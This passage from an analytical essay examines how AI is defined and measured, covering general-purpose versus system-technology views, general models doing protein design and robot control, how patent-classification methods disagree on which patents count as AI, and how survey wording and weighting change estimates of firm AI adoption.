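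Showing that AI is a system doesn't show that it isn't a general-purpose technology, because a technology can be both. Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, and electricity supply is a standard example of a large technical system. Railways and the Internet also appear on lists of both. Vannuccini and Prytkova treat general-purpose technologies as stand-alone devices, but that was never a good description of electricity, which needs everything from the dynamo to the transmission line.

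The policy implications are more convincing. If AI is a general-purpose technology, the usual worry is underinvestment, and governments can respond with subsidies or by buying the technology themselves. If AI is a system, the worry is that its parts don't fit together. Suppose hospitals want software to read scans, but each hospital stores its scans in a different format. A subsidy would give the hospitals more money for software that nobody can train properly, while a common format might solve the problem cheaply. Vannuccini and Prytkova recommend that governments look for the part that is holding back the rest, support shared standards, and keep a few firms from controlling the data and computing power that everyone needs. A government could do all this without settling what kind of technology AI is, but it might not think to do so if it saw AI only as a product that firms underproduce.

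In the version of the paper published in 2024, Vannuccini and Prytkova use the broader term "system technology" and compare AI with infrastructure such as the Internet. Policy writers also apply the term more loosely to the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, the computer and AI. They mean partly that such a technology has many components, as electricity needs generators and cables, and partly that it changes many of a society's systems, such as policing and work. Someone who accepts that AI meets all three criteria for a "general-purpose technology" can still prefer "system technology" in this looser sense, because it directs attention to how societies adapt as well as to economic growth.

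Neither version can define AI. Vannuccini and Prytkova's system includes regulators, cloud companies and the workers who label data, and they acknowledge that its boundaries change as it grows. They also had to decide what counted as AI before they could describe the system around it.

The system view does offer one useful lesson for defining AI, which Baily and colleagues draw in an appendix. They think a definition has to include hardware to be stable, because engineers keep moving tasks between software and hardware. If a definition covers only software, and a new chip takes over a calculation that a program used to do, part of the technology drops out of the definition even though the whole still does the same thing. But if the definition includes hardware, someone must decide which chips are AI. Graphics chips, for example, were first designed to render images and now train most neural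 networks.

### The case that techniques are converging

All of these views more or less assume that AI's techniques are varied. By late 2026 that assumption was less safe, because general language models had begun to do tasks that used to require specialized systems.

Protein design is one such job. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that lab tests found evidence of binding to all five target proteins. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to the targets. Specialized models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the lab, 35 (about 11%) bound to their targets. The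 original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein model, reported 19%, though in a different experiment.

A second round was less demanding because it began with existing antibodies and changed only their sequences. Of the 182 redesigned nanobodies (a small type of antibody), 128, or 70%, still bound. On a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a given feature, OpenAI's latest internal model scored 43.7% to RFdiffusion's 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The general models have caught up with the specialized one on some measures, but they still needed specialized help in the first lab experiment.

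Robots are a second example. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The firm thus treats controlling a robot as one more job for a general model.

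There are also results from real robots, which pose many difficulties that simulations leave out. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, including tying a knot in a rope and unfolding a T-shirt. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among systems for controlling robots, ahead of every system built for the purpose, but notes that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026) compares techniques on the same two-armed robot. On a test of picking out the right object, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time and conventional control software 30%. The comparison comes from a company that sells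 data and testing for AI. Each attempt with Astra cost about $5, so the older methods won't disappear soon.

The protein results are weaker evidence than they seem against the premise that AI's techniques are too varied to define, because RFdiffusion is itself a neural network. Replacing it with GPT-6 would mean replacing one neural network with a more general one. The robot results are stronger evidence, since there a neural network is competing with software that engineers wrote by hand.

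Even then, some variety remains, because these models do part of their work by writing ordinary programs. GPT-6 explored possible protein shapes by writing and running code, and the models in the humanoid test carried code over from practice to the test. Suppose a language model writes a short program that moves a robot's arm by fixed rules, and a factory then runs that program for years without the model. A definition by technique would exclude the program if it depended only on how the program runs, but might include it if it depended on who or what wrote it, a question that wouldn't arise for an identical program written by a human engineer.

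Convergence also wouldn't make all of AI one technology. Steam engines became the most important source of power when they replaced many waterwheels, but that didn't make "sources of power" a single technology. If general models take over most of AI's uses, they will have a good claim to be a single general-purpose technology, probably a better one than "AI" ever had. But points tables, search programs and regressions will still exist, and anyone defining AI will still have to decide whether to include them.

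Convergence makes it even harder to define AI by listing applications. A list works best when each product has one job, so that a program for reading scans is on the list and a program for formatting letters is not. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with demonstrations of formatting legal documents and navigating a government website. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose that a law defined AI as software for controlling robots, scoring credit and designing proteins. If the law went by what a product can do, Astra would be AI even for customers who only used it to format documents. If it went by actual use, Astra would be AI when it controlled the robot arm but not when it formatted legal documents, and OpenAI could not have known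 on the day of release whether a given customer's use would count as AI.

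## What happens when patents are sorted into AI and not AI

Patents are good for testing definitions of AI because each one is a fixed text that describes what an invention does and usually how it works, whereas a product like GPT-6 Astra can do a different job for every customer. Patent offices hold millions of these texts and give each one codes for its field of technology. A researcher can apply two definitions of AI to all of them and compare how many patents, and which ones, match each definition.

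### Two official schemes

In a report on technology trends, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2019), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, describes AI inventions by technique, functional application and application field. Machine learning is a technique. Functional applications are abilities such as speech processing and computer vision (getting information from images). Application fields are mostly industries, such as transportation and telecommunications. A patent on a neural network used to look for tumors in scans would be listed under neural networks as its technique, computer vision as its functional application, and life and medical sciences as its field.

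The scheme divides applications into two groups, functions such as computer vision and industries such as medicine. Computer vision is useful in many industries, and medicine uses many functions besides vision. A single list that put "facial recognition" next to "health care" would hide this, and it would be unclear where a hospital's facial recognition system belonged.

WIPO found nearly 340,000 AI inventions in patent applications since the 1950s. It used 20 application fields, but only 62% of the patents mentioned any of them, so a list of all 20 would leave out 38% of what WIPO counted as AI. Machine learning, the most common technique, was mentioned in only about 40% of the inventions, though others may have used it without saying so. Computer vision, the most common function, appeared in 49%.

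These percentages depend on WIPO first finding the right patents. The three headings sort patents already counted as AI, so the search determines which patents count. According to *Measuring artificial intelligence*, WIPO searches for certain keywords, certain patent office codes, or combinations of the two. Two researchers could use the same headings and still get different totals because one of them searched for more keywords.

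The US Patent and Trademark Office uses one list instead of three. It has a dataset that defines AI as eight "component technologies", which Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, describe roughly as follows:

| Component | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Methods that learn from data |
| Evolutionary computation | Methods inspired by biology, such as choosing the best of many random variations |
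| Natural language processing | Methods for understanding language |
| Speech | Processing audio to understand sequences of words |
| Vision | Getting information from images and video |
| Knowledge processing | Representing facts and deriving new ones from them |
| Planning and control | Making plans to reach specified goals |
| AI hardware | Physical devices designed to run AI software |

Machine learning and evolutionary computation are techniques, while language, speech and vision are functions. Knowledge processing and planning could be either. AI hardware is neither, and defining it requires already knowing what AI software is.

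The list leaves out less because it includes both techniques and functions. A document counts as AI if it fits any one component, so a patent on image recognition qualifies even if it doesn't mention a technique. The list also covers older AI that didn't learn from data. MYCIN would presumably count as knowledge processing, and Deep Blue as planning.

The drawback is that the list covers so much. Pairolero and colleagues note that many patents describe programmable logic that receives a signal from a device and manipulates it to get a desired result, and that it is hard to say when this becomes AI. An electronic thermostat fits that description. At least one of the two published versions of the office's dataset labeled about 1.35 million documents from 1976 to 2020 as planning and control, but only about 377,000 as machine learning.

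The meaning of "AI invention" is also unclear. The office counts a patent document as AI if its abstract or its claims (the statements of what the patent protects) describe the use of any AI component, whether or not that component is new. A patent on a lawn mower with better blades would count if its claims mentioned a camera and standard image recognition for avoiding flower beds, even though the inventor contributed nothing to AI. The same rule applied to electricity would classify most patents on modern machines as electricity patents. This difficulty comes directly from AI's breadth, because more patents mention AI in passing as more industries use it.

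### Four methods and the patents they find

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of identifying AI patents among those granted in the US from 1990 to 2019. The final version, *Measuring artificial intelligence*, appeared online in December 2025.

The keyword method searches patents for about 40 terms, such as "neural network" and "robot", from a list by Cockburn and colleagues. The citation method counts a patent as AI if it cites at least one scientific paper on AI. It misses AI patents that cite no science, and only about a third of the US patents granted in 2019 cited any. The other two methods are WIPO's search and the original version of the patent office's dataset, in which a machine learning program predicts whether each document contains any of the eight components.

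The table gives the results from *Measuring artificial intelligence*. The growth figures compare the number of AI patents granted in the last year of each period with the number in the first.

| | Keywords | Citations | WIPO | Patent office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents, 1990–2019 | 54,145 | 178,004 | 158,652 | 595,047 |
| Growth, 1990–1999 | 98% | 669% | 238% | 387% |
| Growth, 2000–2009 | 39% | 132% | 121% | 116% |
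| Growth, 2010–2019 | 377% | 91% | 302% | 107% |
| Share from pharmaceutical firms | 1% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Share with public support, 2010–2017 | 33% | 52% | 28% | 22% |

The patent office's method finds about 11 times as many AI patents as the keywords do. In the 1990s, all four methods classified 1% to 2% of US patents as AI, but by 2019 their estimates ranged from about 3% to 16.6%.

The methods also produce conflicting growth trends. By the keyword count, AI invention grew slowly for two decades and then took off. By the citation count, it grew very fast in the 1990s and has slowed in each decade since. By the patent office's method, it had begun to slow in 2010. Hötte and colleagues point out that the difference matters for policies such as the 2021 AI strategy, in which the British government assumed a great deal of future innovation. The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because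 growth varied a lot from year to year and most of the differences between the methods are not statistically significant.

The choice of method changes other conclusions too. The share of AI invention that depends on public money is about half under the citation method and about a fifth under the patent office's. The citation method also puts Apple among the ten firms with the most AI patents but leaves out Samsung, which is in the top five by every other method. Most of these differences have simple explanations. For example, universities cite science more than companies do, and governments pay for much of university research. But a reader who saw only one of the four sets of patents wouldn't know there was a difference to explain.

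Even a single method can produce different counts. The 2022 version of the study reported 67,187 keyword patents, and the final version reported about 13,000 fewer, a drop of almost a fifth. Both versions describe the same search, and an appendix to the final version still gives the old figure, so the drop is probably a correction rather than a change in what counted as AI.

### How little the sets overlap

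The smaller sets of AI patents don't all fit inside the larger ones, as they would if the keywords found the core of AI and the other methods added progressively more doubtful cases. The four methods together label about 732,000 patents as AI. The patent office's method, the broadest of the four, leaves out about 137,000 of these.

The usual measure of agreement between two sets is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one:

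$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one method finds 10 patents, another finds 20, and 6 are in both, then 24 patents are in at least one set and the overlap is 6/24, or 25%. In the patent study, no two methods overlapped by more than about 20% in any year.

For all four methods, the measure becomes the number of patents in every set divided by the number in at least one. *Measuring artificial intelligence* reports that the methods agree on 10,062 patents, or 1.37% of the total. The 2022 version reported 10,859 patents, or 1.36%, but 10,859 is 1.48% of that version's total of 735,565. The later count and percentage are consistent with each other.

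The figure of 1.37% exaggerates the disagreement, because the overlap could never have reached 100%. A small set can't overlap much with a large one, even if the large one contains all of it. The keyword set has 54,145 patents and the patent office's has 595,047, so their overlap could be at most 54,145/595,047, or 9.1%. For all four methods, the maximum is 54,145/732,000, or 7.4%. With the 2022 keyword count, these limits would be 11.3% and 9.1%.

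Size doesn't fully explain the low overlap. The WIPO and citation sets are nearly the same size, so their overlap could have been as high as 89%, but it was no more than about 20%. That means they share at most about 56,000 patents, roughly a third of each set. The keyword set provides another check, which doesn't depend on the size of the larger sets. Only 19% of the keyword patents are in all three of the other sets, although those sets should have included nearly all of them if the keywords had found only clear cases.

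### Two versions of the same definition

Low overlap could mean that the methods define AI differently, or that they use the same definition but misclassify different patents. The patent office's dataset can help compare these explanations because the office rebuilt it without changing the definition.

The original version learned to recognize each component from documents that four separate classification systems all placed in it, and from a random selection of documents with no close connection to those. These examples are easy to classify, and a program trained only on clear cases has little basis for classifying doubtful ones.

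For the 2023 update, Pairolero and colleagues added 1,147 documents close to the boundary, which graduate students in AI had labeled by hand. They also added newer AI patents and documents that patent examiners had labeled, and they changed the language model that turns the text into numbers. They ran the new version on 15.4 million patents and published applications. Both versions estimate the probability that a document contains each component, and label it as AI if any probability is at least 50%.

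The new version labeled about 50% more documents as AI each year than the original did. At least one version labeled 376,870 documents published from 1976 to 2020 as machine learning, but the two disagreed about 264,618 of them (70.21%). Only the new version labeled 181,134 of these as machine learning, and only the original labeled the other 83,484. The rate of disagreement ranged from 62.59% for planning and control to 95.35% for evolutionary computation. It was lower for AI as a whole, at 54.99%, because a document can count as AI in both versions for different reasons.

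The two versions had a Jaccard overlap of about 45% for AI as a whole. Pairs of different methods overlapped by 20% or less, so the choice of method seems to matter, though the comparison is rough because it covers different documents and years. Still, 45% is low for two versions of the same definition, so much of the disagreement among the four methods may come from how researchers carried them out rather than from what they meant by AI.

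The disputes were almost never about borderline documents. In 42% of the disputes over machine learning, one version gave a probability of about 90% or more and the other about 10% or less. Both were near the middle, as with 51% and 49%, in only 0.29%. A user who discarded the uncertain predictions would therefore keep nearly all the disputed ones.

### Precision and recall

People have to read the documents to find out which version was right. Researchers usually report the results as precision and recall. Precision is the share of documents labeled AI that are AI, and recall is the share of AI documents that the program finds. Suppose a collection contains 100 AI patents, and a program labels 80 patents as AI, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%.

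The two measures correspond to the two ways a definition can fail. A program with low precision is over-inclusive, and one with low recall is under-inclusive. Together they also determine whether the total is right:

$$\text{number labeled AI} = \text{true number} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

In the example this gives 100 × 0.60/0.75 = 80, so the program undercounts. If precision and recall are equal, the total is correct, but the individual labels may still be poor. A program with 40% for both would label 100 patents as AI, but 60 of them would not be AI patents.

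This is close to what happened with the original dataset. On 368 documents from outside its training examples, its precision was 40.5% and its recall was 37.5%. If those figures hold generally, its count of AI patents was about 7% too low, even though most of the patents it labeled as AI were not. Such a dataset might be good enough for estimating how many AI patents there are, but much worse for studying who owns them.

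To compare the versions, Pairolero and colleagues took 1,000 documents published in 2019 and had three people review 229 disagreements, about 30 for each component. The table gives the scores for AI as a whole and for two of the components.

| | Precision, original | Precision, 2023 update | Recall, original | Recall, 2023 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI | 50.00% | 68.18% | 21.05% | 78.95% |
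| Machine learning | 81.82% | 100.00% | 34.62% | 65.38% |
| AI hardware | 58.33% | 27.78% | 58.33% | 41.67% |

These scores cover only documents on which the two versions disagreed, so they don't measure how either version performs on patents in general. The two recall figures in each row add up to 100% because whenever one version missed an AI document, the other found it. The samples are also small, and the update had an advantage because most of its new boundary examples came from 2018, just before the documents in the test. Still, the update did better on every component except hardware.

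The reviewers judged that 26 of the 28 disputed machine learning documents did belong in that category. In this sample, then, the versions disagreed mostly because one missed a genuine case, rather than because one labeled a document it shouldn't have. That looks like ordinary error by the programs, which better training could reduce.

### Errors and disagreements over meaning

Better training can't settle what the definition means. Suppose a patent describes an elevator that follows fixed rules to decide where to wait for passengers. If everyone agrees that this is planning and control, a program that rejects the patent is wrong. But if some people think fixed rules are too simple to count, there is no agreed answer for the program to learn.

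Pairolero and colleagues found signs of this second problem when they randomly drew 300 documents that the update labeled AI but the original didn't, and gave 100 to each of three reviewers. One reviewer judged 59% of their documents to be AI, and another only 20%. Random samples of that size would almost never differ so much by chance, so the reviewers must have applied different standards for what counts as AI, even though they used the same eight components.

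Patent examiners also found the task difficult. In an evaluation of the original dataset, they identified most of the AI documents in a random sample (81.6% recall) but also labeled many others as AI (34.8% precision).

This also makes the 70.21% harder to interpret. The written definition didn't change between versions, but the examples did, and people had to apply the definition to label the new ones. Some of the apparent change in the program may therefore reflect how a different group of people understood machine learning. To separate the two, researchers could have several people label the same test documents independently. If everyone agreed on a document's label and the program gave a different one, the program would be wrong. How often people disagreed would show how vague the definition was. Neither review of the update could do this, because only one person read each document.

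Hardware is probably the clearest case of disagreement over meaning. Patents on AI software often describe the computer that runs it, and a chip that speeds up AI may also speed up other calculations. Pairolero and colleagues mention quantum computers, which might speed up AI training but also help with cryptography. They suspect the update did worse on hardware because several groups of people had labeled the examples. Including hardware may make a definition more stable, as Baily and colleagues argue, but it also makes the definition harder to apply consistently.

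Even if everyone agreed on what counts as AI, someone would still have to choose the cutoff. The 50% threshold in the patent office's dataset is a convention, and raising it makes the program label fewer documents as AI. Pairolero and colleagues estimate that a threshold of about 86% would bring the total closest to the true number, while 93% would reproduce the original version's total. Neither threshold would select the same documents as the original version.

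The choice between precision and recall also affects widely read statistics. Stanford's AI Index has used patent data from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which searches by keywords and patent codes. It found about 75,000 AI patents and applications published worldwide in 2020. The patent office's original dataset, which uses a threshold chosen to balance precision and recall, contains nearly 150,000 for the United States alone.

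### Whether the conclusions survive

Economists could reply that the methods can pick out different patents as long as they lead to the same conclusions. *Measuring artificial intelligence* gives this some support. Under all four methods, AI patents grew by an average of 12% to 15% a year from 1990 to 2019, compared with 5% for all US patents. All four also showed a growing number of patents outside AI citing AI patents, put IBM, Microsoft and Google among the top five firms, and showed no steady rise in the concentration of AI patenting in a few companies.

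A finding that holds for four sets of patents with so little in common probably doesn't depend on the choice of definition. The study also concludes that every method supports the view of AI as a general-purpose technology, but that conclusion depends partly on how one measures wide use.

The study's main measure is the generality index. It looks at the later patents that cite a group of patents and asks how evenly they are spread across fields of technology:

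$$G = 1 - \sum_j s_j^2$$

Here $s_j$ is the share of citations that come from field $j$. Citations from a patent's own field don't count. If half the citations come from one field, 30% from another and 20% from a third, the index is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. If they all come from one field, the index is zero.

The next table compares the AI sets with all US patents. The index and the number of citing fields use broad fields, such as physics or chemistry, while the last row uses much narrower ones. The number of citing fields comes from Hötte et al. (2022).

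| | Keywords | Citations | WIPO | Patent office | All US patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality index | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Fields citing the average patent | 2.15 | 1.83 | 1.82 | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| Fields assigned to the average patent | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.05 | 1.64 | 1.80 |

All US patents together score higher on the index than any of the AI sets, even though most patents are for narrow inventions. This happens because the index is applied to the whole group. If four patents are cited equally often, each from a single different field, each scores zero on its own, but the group scores 1 − 4 × 0.25², or 0.75. The index therefore can't distinguish a technology with many uses from a mixed collection of inventions with one use each. That is a serious weakness in a test of AI, because people disagree about whether AI is itself a mixed collection.

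The second row avoids this problem because it counts citing fields patent by patent. On average, patents in every AI set are cited by more fields than US patents overall, which is better evidence that AI inventions are widely useful. The last row is a rough measure of how well AI combines with other technologies. AI patents span more fields than the average patent under WIPO's method, but fewer under the patent office's.

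These results also call for caution because computing, a standard example of a general-purpose technology, does badly on both citation measures. The average computing patent has citations from only 1.00 broad field besides its own, and computing scores lower on the generality index than US patents as a whole. Part of the reason may be that citations from a patent's own field don't count, and much of computing's influence has been on other computing. But if computing can fail these tests, passing them doesn't prove much about a set of AI patents.

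The keyword set is the smallest and looks the most like a general-purpose technology. *Measuring artificial intelligence* suggests that researchers who want to study AI as a general-purpose technology may do best to use the keywords or WIPO's method. That is reasonable if they already accept that AI is one. But if they chose the keyword set because it looked general-purpose, they couldn't use it as evidence that AI is general-purpose. The 2022 version warned that people who wanted to show this could do so by choosing keywords.

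The keywords may also have done well because the study's data end in 2019, after a boom in machine learning but before ChatGPT. In July 2025 the researchers asked several chatbots which words they would use to find AI patents. The answers still centered on machine learning, but also included terms for hardware and for complete AI systems. WIPO's method is becoming outdated too, because patent offices have been revising many of the codes it relies on.

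According to the patent office's more recent update, annual US applications for AI patents rose by 33% between 2018 and 2023, from almost 76,000 to just over 101,000. Applications that involved machine learning rose by 142%, from nearly 12,000 to almost 29,000. Both figures come from the same office, program and documents, and both confirm that AI invention is growing. But an official deciding how many more AI examiners to hire would reach very different conclusions depending on which figure they used.

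## What firms report when surveys ask whether they use AI

A patent office can decide for itself whether a patent counts as AI because it has the text. An agency that wants to know how many firms use AI has to ask them, so whoever fills in the form applies the definition, usually with only a sentence or two in the questionnaire as a guide.

### Two ways of asking

The main US source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Census Bureau sends it to 1.2 million businesses in rotation, about 200,000 every two weeks. From September 2023, the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples, but did not define AI.

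This question covers only some applications of AI. A bakery should have answered yes if it used software to decide how many loaves to bake, but no if it only used a chatbot to write its advertisements. The restriction was deliberate. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the question was about production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails.

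The European Union's survey, which its statistics agency Eurostat coordinates across 32 countries, defines AI by a list of technologies. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that the list has eight items, including machine learning, speech recognition, image recognition and natural language generation. A firm counts as a user if it uses any of them for any business purpose, so both bakeries would count.

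Like the US patent office's list, this one mixes techniques with functions. A firm that forecasts its sales by regression also has to decide whether that counts as machine learning. But in a survey, unlike in a patent search, a list has the advantage of jogging people's memories. An office manager who has never thought of dictation software as AI may still tick "speech recognition".

The two designs gave very different results. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of EU firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The US rate that September was 10%, half the EU rate, yet surveys of workers showed more use in the United States than in Europe. They also showed 35% to 40% of American workers using AI on the job when the Census Bureau found that only 5% to 7% of firms used it. Several early papers took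 the low Census figure as a sign that AI was spreading slowly among businesses.

### The change of November 2025

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI use, replacing "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions" and keeping the same examples. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, compares the 10% of firms that reported using AI in September with the 17.3% in the first results under the new wording.

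The change in wording is close to a natural experiment, because the agency, the two-week window and the examples all stayed the same, and AI use can't have grown by seven points in the meantime. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board note, finds that the rate under the old wording rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, or about a third of a point a month. The gap between the two wordings was about two months, because a government shutdown stopped the survey from October 1 to November 13. Growth at the old pace would explain less than one of the seven points, and even triple that pace would explain only about two.

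The effect varied a lot by industry. Among the five large industries Allen compares, the relative increase ranged from 47% in professional, scientific and technical services to 159% in manufacturing. In percentage points, however, the increase was larger in professional services (10.6) than in manufacturing (7.5). These figures imply that the rate rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. Professional firms were therefore almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

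This is probably because "producing goods or services" excludes different uses of AI in different industries. A consultancy that drafts a report with a chatbot is using it to produce its service, but a furniture maker that drafts a sales brochure with the same chatbot isn't using it to produce furniture. The old question was therefore stricter for manufacturers than for consultants, even though it appeared to apply one definition to both.

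The wording also affected what the survey showed about small firms. Under the old question, the smallest firms (one to four employees) and the largest (250 or more) had the highest rates of AI use. Under the new one, the smallest firms' rate is close to that of other small firms and clearly below that of large ones. Researchers trying to explain the smallest firms' high rate under the old question would now need to check whether it was specific to AI used in production.

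The Census Bureau changed the question for everyone at once instead of giving each version to a random half of the sample, so this wasn't a true experiment. At the same time, it added a supplement with many more questions about AI, which could have reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. The supplement probably made little difference, though. In the Census results tabulated in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, the rate averages just under 18% over the first six surveys, which included the supplement, and almost 19% over the next six, which didn't.

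A bigger limitation is that the true rate remains unknown. The change shows that about seven in every hundred firms used AI only in ways that the old question left out, but other firms may use AI in ways that the new question also fails to bring to mind.

### Why the European pattern predicts a higher US rate

The St. Louis Fed used the European survey to estimate what share of U.S. firms would report using AI if asked a broader question. Among European firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organizing business processes, 23% for accounting and controlling, and only about 21% for production processes. So, on average, the share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is about five times the share that use it in production.

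In early 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI in producing goods or services, compared with an EU average of about 4%. If production use and use for any purpose were related in the United States as they are in Europe, 34% of US firms would have been using AI for some purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands. Half that share reported using AI in response to the new question. The gap is larger than this suggests, because the 34% is based on data from early 2025. The share measured by the old question reached 10% later that year, which would raise the prediction to 45.4%.

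Depending on which US figure one chooses, 10%, 17% or 34% of US firms used AI, compared with 20% of EU firms.

The St. Louis Fed considers two explanations for the gap between prediction and result. One is that the European survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, but excluding them from the US survey makes little difference. The other is that one general question detects less AI use than a list of eight technologies, which is consistent with the higher rates in Census supplements that asked more detailed questions. Allen adds that firms used to the old US question may still think they are being asked about substantial use. About 10% to 11% of US respondents answer that they don't know. If all of those firms used AI, the rate at the end of 2025 would have been about 29%, still below 34%.

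The prediction may also be too high, because "producing goods or services" and "production processes" don't seem to mean the same thing to the people answering. The US rate rose from 10% to 17.3%, which suggests that about 58% of American users had been counting their AI as part of production. But when Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) asked firms in the Census supplement which business functions they used AI in, production was among the least common, below information technology, which 41% of users named (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Many firms that answered yes to the old question must therefore have been thinking of something they wouldn't list under production, such as a consultant's report. If so, the old US question was already broader than its European counterpart, and multiplying its result by the European ratio overstates the total.

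### Counting firms and counting employees

Even with the same wording, "the share of the economy that uses AI" can mean several things. Allen compares three US surveys from late 2025:

| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses of all sizes | AI in any business function | 18% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Generative AI used for one's job | 41% of workers |
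| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Business executives | Any of seven categories of AI | 78%, weighted by employment |

AI adoption rates can vary widely depending on how they are calculated. In a hypothetical town with ten firms, nine have 10 employees each and one has 910. The large firm and two of the small ones use AI. If each firm counts equally, the adoption rate is 3/10, or 30%. Weighted by employment, it is (910 + 10 + 10)/1,000, or 93%, the share of employees who work at a firm that uses AI. Most of those employees may not use it themselves. If 300 people at the large firm and 10 at the small ones do, the rate among workers is 31%.

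In general, the rate is

$$\sum_i w_i a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the share of firms in size class $i$ that use AI, and $w_i$ is that class's share of either firms or employment. The next table combines Allen's figures for the US economy with rates from Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, who averaged the six Census surveys up to October 4, 2026. The rate for the smallest class here is a simple average of four narrower classes.

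| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The share of firms that report using AI is about 23% when every firm counts equally and about 34% when firms are weighted by employment. The largest size class contains fewer than 1% of firms but more than half of employment, so it barely affects the first figure and largely determines the second.

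Allen concludes that differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis probably explain most of the spread between 18%, 41% and 78%. More than a quarter of the firms in the executive survey have at least 250 employees, compared with about 2% of those that answer the Census Bureau. Allen gives less weight to how the questions are worded, who answers them, and whether executives feel pressure to report that they use AI.

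Weighting explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%, though. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting the Census rate by employment raises it only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points. The executive survey still finds 69.4% when each of its firms counts equally. Its sample still has too many large firms, but that can't be the whole explanation either. In early 2026, only about 30% of firms with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI, so even a sample made up entirely of such firms would have given about 30%.

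Something other than firm size must account for most of the difference. One possible explanation is the executive survey's definition of AI, which includes robotics, autonomous vehicles, image processing and "other", so a warehouse with robots would count even if nobody there had ever used a chatbot. Executives may also know more about their firms' AI than whoever fills in the Census form, or the executives who agree to take part may run unusual firms. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

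The high rates also include a lot of light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Among workers, the share counted as users depends heavily on how often they must use AI to qualify. In the November 2025 worker survey, 41% used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day.

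The worker survey also suggests that the Census Bureau's 18% is too low for some purposes. Anyone who uses AI at work belongs to a firm where someone uses AI, so the share of employees at such firms should be at least as large as the share of workers who use it. But the Census figure weighted by employment is 32%, while 41% of workers in the worker survey report using AI. Unless the workers are exaggerating, some firms must be answering no even though their employees use AI.

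### What asking about specific uses adds

In a survey supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in any of 15 business functions, such as finance, marketing and human resources. It asked separately which tasks their workers used AI for. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those asked.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while 23% had workers who used it for tasks. So at least 5% of all firms, or more than a fifth of those where workers used AI, didn't count that as the business using AI. The actual share is higher because some firms reported AI in a function but not in any worker's tasks. If an employee of a garden center uses a chatbot to answer customers' emails, the owner might reasonably think that the garden center doesn't use AI in any business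 function, then remember the emails when asked about writing.

Weighted by employment, the task figure is 41%, the same as the share of workers using AI in the other survey. Both figures could be exactly right only if nearly every employee of the firms that reported using AI used it, so firms are probably still missing some of their workers' use.

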